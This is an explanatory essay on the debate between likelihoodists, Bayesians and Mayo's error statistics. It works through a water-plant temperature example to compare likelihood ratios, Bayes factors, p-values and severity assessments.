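# Severe testing and likelihood ratios: must scientific inference control how often it is misled?

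## The disagreement and the statistics needed to follow it

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions about a process from a limited number of observations. Statisticians and philosophers of science have disagreed for decades about what makes those observations evidence. One approach is to compare two hypotheses by how much more probable the data are under one than under the other. A rival approach, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls error statistics, is to judge the method behind a conclusion by how often it would have led to that conclusion by mistake.

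Both approaches apply to an example from Mayo's *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2018). After an accident at a water plant, engineers have repaired the cooling system, which should keep the mean temperature of the discharged water at about 150 degrees Fahrenheit or lower. They take 100 temperature readings at random times, and the readings average 152 degrees. The engineers already know that single readings have a standard deviation of 10 degrees. A true mean above 153 degrees would be an emergency for the ecosystem.

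One engineer asks how well different temperatures account for this average, and finds that it is about 4.5 times as probable if the true mean is 153 as if it is 150. A colleague asks how often the plant would produce an average this high if nothing were wrong, and finds that with a true mean of 150 only about 2 samples in 100 would average 152 or more. Both calculations are correct. The first gives a reason to prefer 153 to 150, but the second supports only the weaker claim that the water is warmer than 150, which does not justify declaring an emergency.

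### The model behind both calculations

Both engineers needed a statistical model for their calculations. A statistical model is an idealised description of how the data arise that gives a probability to every possible result. Here the model treats the readings as independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation 10. It does not specify the true mean temperature, written μ. A quantity that a model leaves unspecified in this way is called a parameter.

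Averages vary less than single readings. The average of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of 10/√100, or 1 degree, which is called its standard error. If μ is 150, about 95% of such averages fall between 148 and 152, so the engineers' result is at the edge of what a healthy plant usually produces.

The hypothesis μ = 150 is simple because it fixes the probability of every outcome. The hypothesis μ > 150 is composite because it covers 151, 153 and every other value above 150, each of which gives the outcomes different probabilities. If the engineers did not know the standard deviation, even μ = 150 would be composite. Mayo tests the null hypothesis, μ ≤ 150, against the alternative, μ > 150. A null hypothesis is the reference claim that a test may lead its user to reject.

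All of this assumes that a bell curve describes the readings fairly well. In the comments under *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests*, one reader pointed out that with a more sharply peaked distribution of the same centre and spread, the engineers could raise the alarm at 151.5 instead of 152 without more false alarms. Mayo replied that the example is deliberately simple because the published disputes nearly all use normal data with a known standard deviation. The objection does not favour either engineer, since the ratio of 4.5 also assumes the bell curve.

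### Likelihood

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data that the engineers in fact observed. For a continuous quantity such as temperature the probability of any exact value is zero, so statisticians use the density instead, which is the height of the bell curve at the observed value. For an average of 152 and a standard error of 1,

$$L(\mu) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(152-\mu)^2/2}.$$

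The data stay fixed at 152 while μ varies. (Using all 100 readings instead of their average would multiply every likelihood by the same factor, which cancels when one likelihood is divided by another.) The table gives the likelihood of each of six possible true means, along with the probability of an average of 152 or higher, which is the quantity the colleague cares about.

| True mean μ (°F) | Likelihood, given an average of 152 | Probability of an average of 152 or more |
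|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 150 | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| 151 | 0.242 | 0.159 |
| 152 | 0.399 | 0.500 |
| 153 | 0.242 | 0.841 |
| 154 | 0.054 | 0.977 |

The ratio of 4.5 is 0.242 divided by 0.054. The middle column is symmetric around its peak at 152, so 150 and 154 have equal likelihoods. The right-hand column rises throughout because it also includes averages the engineers did not observe.

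The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives the data, which is easy to confuse with the probability that the hypothesis is true. Mayo's *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019) gives the example of a firm that sends out a letter listing its stock picks, all of which have gone up. The hypothesis that the firm's method always picks winners gives this record a probability of 1, so the hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, the highest possible. That doesn't show that the hypothesis is probably true, especially if the firm may have chosen which picks to list after seeing how they did. Two incompatible theories can also both have a likelihood of 1, if each predicts the data perfectly, but they cannot both have a probability of 1.

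Likelihoods, unlike probabilities, do not have to add up to 1. Suppose someone guesses right twice and then wrong once in a tasting test, and let θ be the chance of a right guess on each trial. The likelihood of θ is θ²(1 − θ), which is 0.125 for θ = 0.5 and 0.032 for θ = 0.2. The area under this curve from θ = 0 to θ = 1 is 1/12. In the water-plant case the area is 1, but that is a peculiarity of the normal model and does not make the likelihoods probabilities of hypotheses.

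### P-values and rates of error

The colleague's figure is a p-value, which Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, define as the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the analysis were true. At μ = 150 the p-value is 0.023. An average as high as 152 is less probable at the lower temperatures the null hypothesis allows, so the p-value is largest at 150. Mayo gives the figure as 0.025 in the 2018 excerpt and about 0.02 in *Severe Testing* (2025), an article comparing error statistics with Bayesian tests. These small differences are due to rounding.

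The p-value counts averages above 152 as well as the observed 152 because any particular result is improbable under a continuous model. Mayo points out that an engineer who sounded the alarm at every improbable result would very probably sound it by mistake. Counting the whole range from 152 upwards makes the rate of false alarms known. If μ is 150, a p-value of 0.023 or less occurs in 2.3% of samples.

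Suppose the engineers decide, before they look at the data, to reject the null hypothesis whenever the average reaches 152. They can then make two kinds of mistake. A Type I error is rejecting the null when it is true, which happens 2.3% of the time at μ = 150. A Type II error is failing to reject the null when the water is too warm, and how often that happens depends on the true mean. If the true mean is 153, they would miss the problem in 16% of samples and detect it in the other 84%. That 84% is the power of the test against 153. The power against 151 is only 16%, so they would miss a plant running one degree too hot about five times in six.

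These rates are error probabilities. They describe the rule over hypothetical repetitions, whereas the p-value describes a particular result. The p-value equals the Type I error rate here only because the average landed exactly on the cut-off. If the average had been 153, the p-value would have been about 0.001, but the Type I error rate would still have been 2.3%.

Neither a p-value nor a likelihood is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Error statisticians treat μ as a fixed unknown and, except in special cases, assign no probabilities to its possible values.

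### Priors, posteriors and the Bayes factor

Bayesians do assign them. A prior probability expresses how credible a hypothesis is before the data come in, and a posterior probability expresses how credible it is afterwards. Bayes's theorem connects the two. Write x for the data, H₁ for μ = 153 and H₀ for μ = 150. The theorem gives P(H₁ | x) = P(x | H₁) P(H₁) / P(x), with a matching expression for H₀. Dividing one by the other removes P(x) and leaves

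$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid x)}{P(H_0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)} \times \frac{P(x \mid H_1)}{P(x \mid H_0)}.$$

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which depends on the data. For two simple hypotheses, the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio, which is 4.5 here. Suppose 150 and 153 are the only candidates. An engineer who starts out thinking them equally probable ends with a probability of 0.82 for 153. An engineer who trusts the repair and gives 153 a prior probability of 0.1 ends with 0.33. The two engineers have the same readings and likelihoods, but only the first now thinks an emergency is likely.

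A composite hypothesis such as "the water is warmer than 150" gives no single probability to an average of 152, because each temperature above 150 gives a different one. A Bayesian averages these likelihoods, weighting each temperature by how credible it is if the composite hypothesis is true. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, write the average as an integral, but whole degrees are enough to illustrate it. With equal weight on 151, 152, 153 and 154, the average likelihood is 0.234, and dividing by the 0.054 for μ = 150 gives a Bayes factor of 4.3 in favour of warmer water. If the weight is spread equally over the ten temperatures from 151 to 160, most of it falls on values that fit the readings badly, and the factor drops to 1.7. With twenty temperatures, up to 170, it is 0.87, so the same readings slightly favour 150.

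So a Bayes factor can depend on prior weights even when nobody has said how probable the two hypotheses are overall. Van Dongen and colleagues count this as a strength because it makes researchers work out in advance what their theory predicts. Critics object that the weights can be chosen arbitrarily, as in the example above, where the readings don't determine whether the weights should stop at 154 or 170.

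### Three camps and one question

All parties to the disagreement use likelihoods, including those who use error rates. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the theory of Type I and Type II errors, proved that the most powerful test between two simple hypotheses is based on the likelihood ratio. The textbook chapter *Likelihoods* describes this result as the basis for choosing when to reject. The parties differ over what else an assessment of evidence needs.

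Pure likelihoodists think it needs nothing else. Their leading figure, the statistician Richard Royall, separated three questions, which *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* quotes: what to believe after an observation, what to do, and how to interpret the observation as evidence about one hypothesis against another. He leaves belief to prior and posterior probabilities and action to methods that control error rates. For evidence, he uses the law of likelihood, the principle that data favour whichever hypothesis made them more probable. Without prior weights for averaging over the possible temperatures, a pure likelihoodist cannot give one ratio for μ > 150 against μ ≤ 150 and has to compare particular temperatures.

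Bayesians accept the likelihoodist's ratios and add priors, which let them handle composite hypotheses and say how credible a hypothesis is given the data. Most also accept the likelihood principle, which holds that the data should affect an inference only through the likelihoods. Bayesians do not all use the same methods. The statistician Andrew Gelman, for instance, objects to tests based on Bayes factors.

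Error statisticians deny that likelihoods are enough, and they don't use priors either. In Mayo's version, there is good evidence for a claim only if it has passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false.

Mayo often groups likelihoodists and Bayesians together as "probabilists". A review of Mayo's 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the two are "miles apart philosophically", because a likelihood ratio measures evidence and a posterior probability measures belief. The objection is fair, since the engineers who ended at 0.33 and 0.82 disagree about what to believe, yet a likelihoodist can tell both that they have the same evidence. But Mayo has a reason for the grouping, because once the data are collected, neither a likelihood ratio nor a Bayes factor changes with the error rate of the procedure that produced the data.

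All camps agree that error rates have some use. An engineer deciding whether to take 100 readings or 400 should want to know how often each plan would miss a dangerous temperature. Royall agrees that the probability of being misled matters when planning a study, but holds that it stops mattering once the study is over. Van Dongen and colleagues want Bayesians to consider severe testing when they choose hypotheses and design experiments. They accept that the Bayesian evaluation of finished results stays the same whether or not the test was severe. Mayo holds that error rates also help to determine which claims the finished data have tested well and which badly.

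The disagreement is over whether a method's error rate matters only when someone plans a study, or also when someone interprets its result. A natural argument for the first view is that the engineers have an average of 152, and the other averages they might have obtained seem to tell them about their procedure but nothing more about the water. Mayo answers in *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* that the low error rate matters because of what it reveals about this plant today. If the true mean were 150 or lower, the method would have given an average below 152 over 97% of the time. The result of 152 is therefore a reason to think this water is too warm, whatever happens at other plants.

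The dispute is still open. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, collect 21 properties that different schools have wanted from a measure of evidence, and observe that no single measure has satisfied everyone. The dispute also matters in practice. Suppose one crew stops at 100 readings because it had planned to, another stops there because its running average has just climbed to 152, and their readings are identical. Royall would interpret the two sets the same way, while Mayo would want to know which crew had taken each set.

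## Computing and reading a likelihood ratio

The engineer who compared 153 with 150 was applying the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking stated in 1965. Under this law, data favour whichever hypothesis makes them more probable. Hacking added that a scientist should reject a hypothesis only when some rival has much better support, a rule quoted in *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), a post on Mayo's blog. Without such a rival, the scientist keeps the hypothesis even if it fits the data badly.

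In a 1972 book, the statistician A. W. F. Edwards restricted the law to hypotheses within one statistical model. As Etz (2015) explains, Edwards also combined the law with the likelihood principle into a single axiom, under which the data contribute only the likelihood ratio to a comparison. Edwards preferred to work with the logarithm of the ratio, while Royall, in 1997, used the ratio itself to measure the strength of evidence.

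Bayesians can derive the law from Bayes's theorem, because the data affect the odds between two hypotheses only through the likelihood ratio. Likelihoodists want a measure that works without priors, so they have to assume the law as an axiom instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* points out.

### The ratios at the water plant

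For two candidate temperatures μ₁ and μ₀, with an observed average of 152 and a standard error of 1, the constant in front of the bell curve cancels and the ratio is

$$\frac{L(\mu_1)}{L(\mu_0)} = e^{\left[(152-\mu_0)^2-(152-\mu_1)^2\right]/2}.$$

The ratio depends only on how far each temperature is from 152. The readings favour 152 over 150 by e², or about 7.4. They favour 151 over 150 by e^1.5, or about 4.5, the same as for 153, because 151 and 153 are both one degree from 152. Above 154, the readings favour 150 instead, by a factor of 12 at 155. No temperature fits the readings better than 152, so the highest ratio they can give against 150 is about 7.4.

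*Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* reproduces an example from Royall in which the likelihood ratio depends heavily on which two success rates are compared. A new treatment succeeds in 9 of 17 patients. Researchers put the old treatment's success rate at about 0.2 and hoped for 0.8 from the new one. Each success is four times as probable under 0.8 as under 0.2, and each failure is a quarter as probable, so nine successes and eight failures give a ratio of 4 in favor of 0.8. If the researchers compare 0.5 with 0.2 instead, the same results give a ratio of 89 in favor of 0.5. Royall declines to combine such ratios into a single verdict on whether the success rate is above 0.2, because that claim also covers 0.9, and the results are 22 times as probable under 0.2 as under 0.9.

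### Benchmarks of 8 and 32

Royall used two urns to give these numbers some meaning. One holds only white balls, and the other holds half white and half black. Someone picks an urn and draws balls from it, putting each one back before drawing again. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1 from the first urn and 1/2 from the second, so each white ball doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of the first. Three white balls in a row give a ratio of 8, which Royall proposed as a benchmark for fairly strong evidence. Five in a row give 32, his benchmark for strong evidence.

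On this scale, the evidence for 153 over 150 is slightly stronger than drawing two white balls in a row, and the evidence for 152 over 150 is slightly weaker than drawing three. If the engineers took more readings and the average stayed at 152, the likelihood ratio for 152 over 150 would pass 8 at 104 readings in total and 32 at 174.

These benchmarks are stricter than the usual threshold for statistical significance. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) shows that in coin tossing a p-value of 0.05 cannot correspond to a likelihood ratio above 6.8. The normal model gives the same limit if the p-value counts departures in both directions. The average is then 1.96 standard errors from the null value, and the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting rival over the null is e^(1.96²/2), or about 6.8. So a result that only just reaches significance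 isn't even fairly strong evidence by Royall's standard, whichever rival the researcher chooses.

The cut-offs are conventions. Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, uses 8 as the boundary between weak and strong evidence but warns against attaching much significance to it, because what counts as strong depends on the problem.

### The case for the ratio

Likelihoodists compare hypotheses because a low probability of the data under one hypothesis is, on its own, little evidence against it. In Tokhadze's genetic example, two people both carry a gene variant found in 1 person in 10,000. The probability that both carry it is about 0.00005 if they are siblings and 0.00000001 if they are unrelated. The shared variant therefore favours the sibling hypothesis by a factor of 5,000, yet anyone who rejected hypotheses merely for making the data improbable would reject that hypothesis.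 Mayo also rejects that rule, but likelihoodists think the solution is to compare the hypothesis with a specific rival.

The ratio also needs no priors when both hypotheses are simple. If 25% of philosophy undergraduates are introverts, a randomly chosen one is an introvert with probability 0.25, and people can agree on that whether or not they believe the 25% figure. Likelihoodists would like scientific journals to publish only likelihoods of this kind and leave readers to combine them with their own priors.

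Ratios from independent studies multiply. Suppose a second crew takes another 100 readings and gets an average of 151. That average favours 150 over 153 by 4.5, which exactly cancels the first crew's result. Pooling all 200 readings gives the same answer, since the combined average of 151.5 lies midway between 150 and 153. Multiplying works only if both crews compare the same two temperatures. Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, points out that it fails if each study uses whichever value fits its own data best. The first crew's data favour their best-fitting value over 150 by 7.4, and the second crew's favour theirs by 1.6. These ratios multiply to 12, but the pooled readings favour their best-fitting value over 150 by only 9.5.

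Finally, a given likelihood ratio has the same effect on the odds whatever the sample size. In Royall's medical example, a single success would also give a ratio of 4 for 0.8 over 0.2, so it should shift the odds between those two rates as much as 9 successes in 17 do. (The two results do differ for other pairs of rates. One success favours 0.5 over 0.2 by only 2.5.) The effect of a given p-value, however, depends on the sample size. If the engineers had taken 400 readings averaging 151, the standard error would have been half a degree and the p-value would again have been 0.023. Yet those readings would have favoured 150 over 153 by about 400 to 1, whereas the original readings favour 153.

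### Does a ratio of 8 always mean the same?

Hacking came to doubt that equal ratios mean equal support in different problems, and later gave up the law of likelihood. In a 1972 review of Edwards's book, Hacking imagined an army that captures enemy tanks at random and reads the serial numbers on their engines, which start at 0001. One tank has the number 2176. If the enemy made N tanks, and N is at least 2176, the probability of capturing this particular one is 1/N. The best-supported total is therefore 2176, and its likelihood ratio against a total of 3000 is 3000/2176, or 1.38. Normally distributed measurements can give the same ratio, as when the readings at the water plant favour 152 over 152.8 by 1.38. Hacking saw no reason to call the support equally strong in the two kinds of case.

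Larger ratios raise the same doubt. In the tank problem, a ratio of 8 separates totals of 2176 and 17,408, while at the plant it separates temperatures of 152 and just under 150. Edwards had accepted this limitation and disclaimed any "absolute comparison of different hypotheses on different data", in a passage that Vieland quotes. Vieland thinks he conceded too much, because if ratios can't be compared across problems, it is unclear what a ratio means in any one of them.

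A likelihoodist can answer that a ratio of 8 multiplies the odds by 8 whether the odds concern urns, tanks or water. This is true, and it gives the ratio a common meaning for anyone who has prior odds. But it explains the strength of evidence by its effect on belief, and likelihoodists had hoped to measure evidence without involving belief. Mayo points to a different calibration, in which Neyman and Pearson calculated how probable a ratio that large would be under the various hypotheses.

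Vieland tries to build a proper scale for evidence. The proposal compares a single likelihood ratio to the volume of a fluid, which can't be used to work out the temperature without the pressure. Evidence may likewise depend on two measurable things. In Vieland's example, a coin that is either fair or biased towards tails lands heads in 2 of 10 tosses. The likelihood ratio against a fair coin is 6.9 for a 0.2 chance of heads and 4.4 for a 0.1 chance. Plotting the ratio for every chance from 0 to 0.5 gives a curve, and Vieland's measure is the height of its peak divided by the area under it. Here that is 6.9 divided by 2.0, or 3.4.

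Vieland chose this quantity because it behaves as evidence intuitively should. It grows with the number of tosses if the proportion of heads stays the same. As that proportion rises from zero towards a half, the quantity first falls as the case for bias weakens, then rises as the case for a fair coin strengthens. The peak alone doesn't follow this pattern, because it never drops below 1 and so never favours the fair coin. Each new toss also matters less to the measure when there is already a lot of evidence, as Vieland wants.

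One difficulty is that the measure gives the strength of the evidence but not its direction. For example, 5 heads in 10 tosses, which favour a fair coin, score 5.4. Another is that likelihoodists need not accept the intuition that later tosses add less evidence. Under the ordinary ratio, the hundred-and-first tail in a row doubles the support for a coin that always lands tails, just as the first one did. Vieland expects it to add less because after 100 tails we are already quite sure the coin is biased, but a likelihoodist can reply that our belief levels off while the evidence keeps growing.

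Vieland does not claim to have proved the measure correct, and compares it to early thermoscopes, which were useful in experiments before anyone had an absolute scale of temperature. So Hacking's doubt still applies to comparisons between problems. It matters less within a single problem, where the engineers can still say that 151 and 153 have equal support and that both have more than 150.

### Evidence without belief

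Even a perfectly calibrated ratio would not settle whether the engineers should believe the water is at 153 degrees. Royall's three questions (what do the data say, what should I believe, and what should I do?) can have different answers, as medical testing shows. Tokhadze describes a tuberculosis test that is 99% reliable, meaning it detects 99% of people who have the disease and gives a false alarm for 1% of those who don't. A positive result therefore favours tuberculosis over its absence by 99 to 1, about three times Royall's benchmark for strong evidence.

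Suppose the patient is a randomly chosen person in England, where Tokhadze puts the incidence of tuberculosis at about 9.2 per 100,000. In a million such people, about 92 have the disease. Of these, 91 test positive, as do about 10,000 healthy people. So fewer than 1 in 100 of those who test positive have tuberculosis, even though a positive result raises the probability of the disease nearly a hundredfold.

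Deciding what to believe here requires the incidence as well as the ratio, and deciding what to do also requires knowing the consequences of being wrong. A doctor might reasonably prescribe a harmless drug after one positive test but would want far more certainty before prescribing a dangerous one. Likelihoodists answer only the question about evidence because they can answer it from the data and the two hypotheses alone.

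In *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist*, Gandenberger (2014) argues against the view that likelihoods alone can provide an adequate and self-contained methodology for science. Gandenberger argues that such a methodology must include good rules for committing to hypotheses. He sets out minimal requirements for such a rule and proves that no rule based purely on likelihoods meets them. In a later paper, *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, he concludes that likelihoodism cannot replace the other two approaches in the reform of scientific statistics.

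In the tuberculosis example, a doctor who followed the rule "believe the better-supported hypothesis whenever the ratio is at least 99" would believe every positive result and be wrong about more than 99% of them. A higher threshold would help with this disease, but the rule would still fail with a rarer one.

Tokhadze presents a simplified version of another case from Gandenberger. A machine contains ten numbered tickets, and each time it runs, it selects any number of them, from none to all ten. It either gives each ticket a 50% chance or follows a rule that selects the same set every time. On its first run it selects tickets 0, 4, 6 and 8. Under random selection, the probability of that exact set is 1/1,024. If the machine always selects those four, the probability is 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1,024 in favour of the fixed set. But whichever tickets had come out, some fixed-set hypothesis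 would have had the same advantage, so a single run is no reason to believe that the machine follows a rule. If someone proposes a threshold above 1,024, Gandenberger can add tickets until the ratio exceeds it.

Likelihoodists have replied in two ways. The philosopher Elliott Sober recommends being a Bayesian when the priors have empirical support, as they do for tuberculosis, and otherwise asking only which hypothesis the evidence favors. This is consistent but leaves much unanswered. Sober concedes that no frequencies can supply a prior for general relativity or Darwin's theory, and Tokhadze worries that if likelihoodists refuse to discuss belief in such cases, scientific theories could rarely guide what we believe.

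Tokhadze replies that the threshold can vary from problem to problem. If it is slightly above 1,024 for the ticket machine, one run isn't enough to justify belief in a fixed set. If the machine then selects the same four tickets again, the ratio rises to over a million, and belief is justified. This avoids the counterexample but leaves open how to choose the threshold. By Bayes's theorem, the better-supported hypothesis becomes more probable than its rival when the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against it, so a sensible threshold already reflects prior odds.

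Tokhadze accepts prior odds as long as nobody has to assign either hypothesis its own probability. Scientists can sometimes judge two hypotheses about equally plausible from their simplicity, explanatory scope and record of prediction. One example is a 2001 brain-imaging study by Joshua Greene and colleagues of why people will divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but object to pushing someone in front of it to save the five. The scans showed more activity in regions associated with emotion when people considered the pushing case. This favours the theory that cases like pushing provoke stronger emotions over the theory that people apply one moral rule to both cases. If the two theories were about equally plausible beforehand, the emotional one is now more probable than the other, even if some third theory is better than both. Tokhadze admits that people can't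 always compare priors objectively, and gives the debate over whether God designed the constants of physics as an example.

Comparing two theories takes less information than assigning each a probability. But this doesn't refute Gandenberger, because no one can tell from the likelihoods whether two theories started out equally plausible.

Bayesians avoid the problem by using priors from the start. Suppose a Bayesian gives random selection by the ticket machine a prior probability of 1/2 and divides the other 1/2 equally among the 1,024 possible fixed sets, so that each starts at 1/2,048. The first run rules out 1,023 of them, and the likelihood ratio of 1,024 in favour of the remaining one exactly offsets its low prior. Random and fixed selection are still equally probable, which matches the intuition that the first run is no evidence about which kind of machine it is.

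The drawback is that the priors have to come from somewhere. Titelbaum (2024) notes that the content of a hypothesis can fix its likelihood, but this doesn't settle its prior. A Bayesian might try to be neutral by using the principle of indifference, which gives every hypothesis equal probability when nothing favours one over another. Tokhadze illustrates the problem with this rule using theories of quantum gravity. With three theories, plus the possibility that all of them are wrong, each option gets a probability of 1/4. If a physicist adds a fourth theory, each gets 1/5, although nothing has been learned about the first three. Many Bayesians therefore let scientists use their personal degrees of belief, which brings in the subjectivity that likelihoodists wanted to avoid.

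In *Two Principles of Evidence and Their Implications*, Gandenberger (2015) describes choosing a statistical method as a trade-off. Scientists would like a method that respects what the data mean as evidence, directly guides belief or action, and uses only inputs grounded in evidence. Gandenberger argues that likelihoodists give up the guidance, Bayesians accept ungrounded inputs, and frequentists, including error statisticians, fail to respect the evidence. Gandenberger concludes that scientists should use Bayesian methods more, despite the difficulty of choosing priors. But the objection to frequentist methods assumes the likelihood principle, which Mayo rejects.

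## Computing and reading a severity assessment

Mayo's account of evidence started from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations support a theory only if they come from serious attempts to refute it. *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny* (Mayo, 2006) quotes a fuller statement of his view, which adds that critics should look for faults where existing knowledge suggests they might be. Popper never worked out how to measure the severity of a test. When a theory survived a test, he refused to call it reliable and would say only that it might be true.

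In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), Mayo kept Popper's demand for severe tests but defined severity by error probabilities. On this view, what matters is how probably the test would have exposed a flaw, not how sincerely the scientist tried to find one. Mayo and Spanos's *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (2006) turned the idea into a formula for standard statistical tests. Mayo applied the formula to the water plant in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018).

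### The severity principles

Under the weak severity principle, as described in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing* (2022), data are not evidence for a claim if little or nothing has been done to rule out the ways the claim could be false. A firm that mails out a list of its winning stocks as evidence of skill violates this principle, because it could have produced such a list by picking stocks at random.

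According to the strong severity principle, a test result is evidence for a claim if the test was highly capable of finding flaws in the claim and found few or none. Mayo illustrates this in *Excursion 1 Tour I (2nd stop): Probabilism, Performance, and Probativeness* (2018) with the example of weighing herself before and after a trip to Britain. Before the trip, she uses three different scales, which agree with one another and all register an extra three pounds when she holds three one-pound books. Afterward, all three show a gain of four to five pounds and still weigh the books correctly. The scales could hardly all be wrong about her weight in the same way and still be accurate for the books, so she concludes that she has gained about four pounds.

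This conclusion is more secure than any single reading, an effect Mayo calls "lift-off". The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that an overall inference built from several local claims cannot be more probable than any one of them. That is true of a theory that needs all its parts to be correct. But the weight gain is a single claim with three separate pieces of evidence, and it could be true even if one scale were faulty. The reviewer also complains that Mayo gives no rule for when lift-off applies to a large theory, and the scales example doesn't provide one.

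Someone can accept the weak principle without the strong one, and Mayo thinks the weak one alone would prevent many bad inferences. Mayo and Spanos combine both in a two-part requirement. They count data as good evidence for a claim if the data fit the claim and would very probably have fit it less well if it were false. Likelihoodists and Bayesians also measure how well data fit hypotheses, but Mayo (2004) argues in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* that they leave out the second part. Two sets of data can fit a claim equally well even though one came from a procedure that would probably have produced a good fit even if the claim were false.

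### What an average of 152 supports

Suppose the engineers want to know whether their average of 152 is good evidence that the water is warmer than 151. The average agrees with this claim, since it is above 151. The engineers then assume the claim is false, so that the true mean is 151 or lower, and calculate the probability of getting an average of 152 or lower. Such an average would fit the claim no better than the one they got.

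They only have to calculate this for a true mean of exactly 151, because cooler water would produce averages below 152 even more often. With a standard error of 1, an average of 152 is one standard error above 151, and 84% of a bell curve lies below that point. The claim therefore passes with severity 0.84. For any temperature μ₁, the formula is

$$\mathrm{SEV}(\mu > \mu_1) = \Pr(\bar{X} \le 152;\ \mu = \mu_1),$$

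where X̄ is the average that a sample might produce. The table gives the results for an average of 152 and, for comparison, for an average of 153.

| Claim about the true mean | Severity, average of 152 | Severity, average of 153 |
|---|---|---|
| above 149 | 0.999 | more than 0.999 |
| above 150 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| above 151 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| above 152 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| above 153 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

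An average of 152 is good evidence that the water is above 150 and fairly good evidence that it is above 151, but poor evidence of an emergency. If the true mean were exactly 153, 84% of samples would average more than 152, so anyone who inferred "above 153" from an average of 152 or more would usually be wrong.

The table helps prevent the common mistake of treating a statistically significant result, which counts against 150, as evidence that the water is much warmer than 150. Mayo recommends reporting at least one claim that the data do not support alongside those they do. "Above 152" is a convenient choice because a claim that the true mean exceeds the observed average always has a severity of 0.5 in this kind of test.

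### What an average of 151 supports

Now suppose the average is 151. The p-value is 0.16 and the engineers don't reject the null hypothesis, so the plant's managers may want to announce that the repair has worked. To assess a claim that the water is no warmer than some temperature, the engineers reverse the calculation and find the probability of an average above 151 if the water is warmer than that. They calculate this probability at the temperature named in the claim.

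| Claim about the true mean | Severity, average of 151 |
|---|---|
| 150 or lower | 0.16 |
| 150.5 or lower | 0.31 |
| 151 or lower | 0.50 |
| 152 or lower | 0.84 |
| 153 or lower | 0.98 |

The managers can't conclude that the plant is working properly, because they have little evidence that the water is at 150 or below. If it were slightly warmer than 150, only about 16% of samples would have averaged more than 151, so the test had little chance of revealing the problem. But they can rule out the emergency, because they have good evidence that the water is no warmer than 153. At 153, about 98% of samples would have averaged more than 151.

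A worse test would not even rule out the emergency. *Tour I* (2018), a chapter of Mayo's book, describes one that ignores every reading except the first and the last. The average of two readings has a standard error of about 7 degrees, so the engineers could keep the false-alarm rate at 2.3% by raising the alarm only when that average exceeds 164. They would then detect a true mean of 153 in about 6% of samples, compared with 84% for the original test. The absence of an alarm would therefore be almost no evidence against an emergency. If the two readings averaged 151, the claim "153 or lower" would pass with a severity of only 0.61.

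### Power and confidence intervals

Power and severity are easy to confuse because they use the same bell curves. The engineers can calculate power before taking any readings, and the power against 153 is 0.84 whatever average they obtain. Severity depends on that average, which is why the two columns of the first table differ.

After a significant result, severity also falls as the test's power against the claimed value rises. The test has more power against 153 than against 151, but an average of 152 is better evidence for "above 151" than for "above 153". Mayo's post *A statistically significant result indicates H’ (μ > μ’) when POW(μ’) is low* (2022) gives a logical reason. Water that is at least 153 degrees is also at least 152, so the evidence for the first claim can't be better than the evidence for the second. If high power made a significant result more convincing, the evidence for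 the first claim would have to be better.

The same mistake leads people to overrate barely significant results from large samples. With 10,000 readings, the standard error is 0.1, and an average of 150.2 is as significant as 152 was with 100 readings. But the claim that the water's mean temperature is above 151 has a severity of practically zero, compared with 0.84 in the smaller study. The larger study is more sensitive, so it can reach significance when the water is only slightly too warm.

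Confidence intervals are closer to severity. The usual 95% interval for an average of 152 runs from about 150.04 to 153.96, and the claim "above 150.04" has a severity of 0.975. The engineers could reproduce all the severities in the first table by computing one-sided intervals at different confidence levels. A single interval, however, does not distinguish between the values inside it. Both 151 and 153 are in the 95% interval, although the readings support "above 151" much better than "above 153".

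In *Tour I*, Mayo grants that severity is, formally, just a good rule of thumb for using existing error probabilities. A researcher who already reports confidence intervals at several levels would learn no new numbers from it. Mayo adds an interpretation of the existing numbers as a measure of how well the data have tested each claim.

### Severity beside the likelihood ratio

The two engineers' methods can now be compared directly, using the original average of 152.

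| Temperature μ₁ | Likelihood ratio, μ₁ over 150 | Severity of "above μ₁" |
|---|---|---|
| 151 | 4.5 | 0.84 |
| 152 | 7.4 | 0.50 |
| 153 | 4.5 | 0.16 |
| 154 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The likelihood ratio over 150 is the same for 151 and 153, but the severity differs sharply. The two columns are consistent because they concern different claims. The likelihood ratio compares one exact temperature with another, while severity applies to the claim that the temperature is above a given limit. A likelihoodist who reports a ratio of 4.5 for 153 over 150 has not said that the water is above 153, and can add that the readings favour 152 over 153 by a ratio of 1.6.

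The ratio can mislead someone who treats it as evidence for 153 in general. Suppose a valve has only two settings, which keep the water at 150 and 153. If the mean were not 153, it would have to be 150, and 98% of samples would then average less than 152. The claim that the mean is 153 would therefore pass with severity 0.98, and both engineers could agree that the valve is probably on the wrong setting, as long as neither setting was much more plausible beforehand. At the real plant, the temperature can also be 151 or 152, and ruling out 150 does not rule those out.

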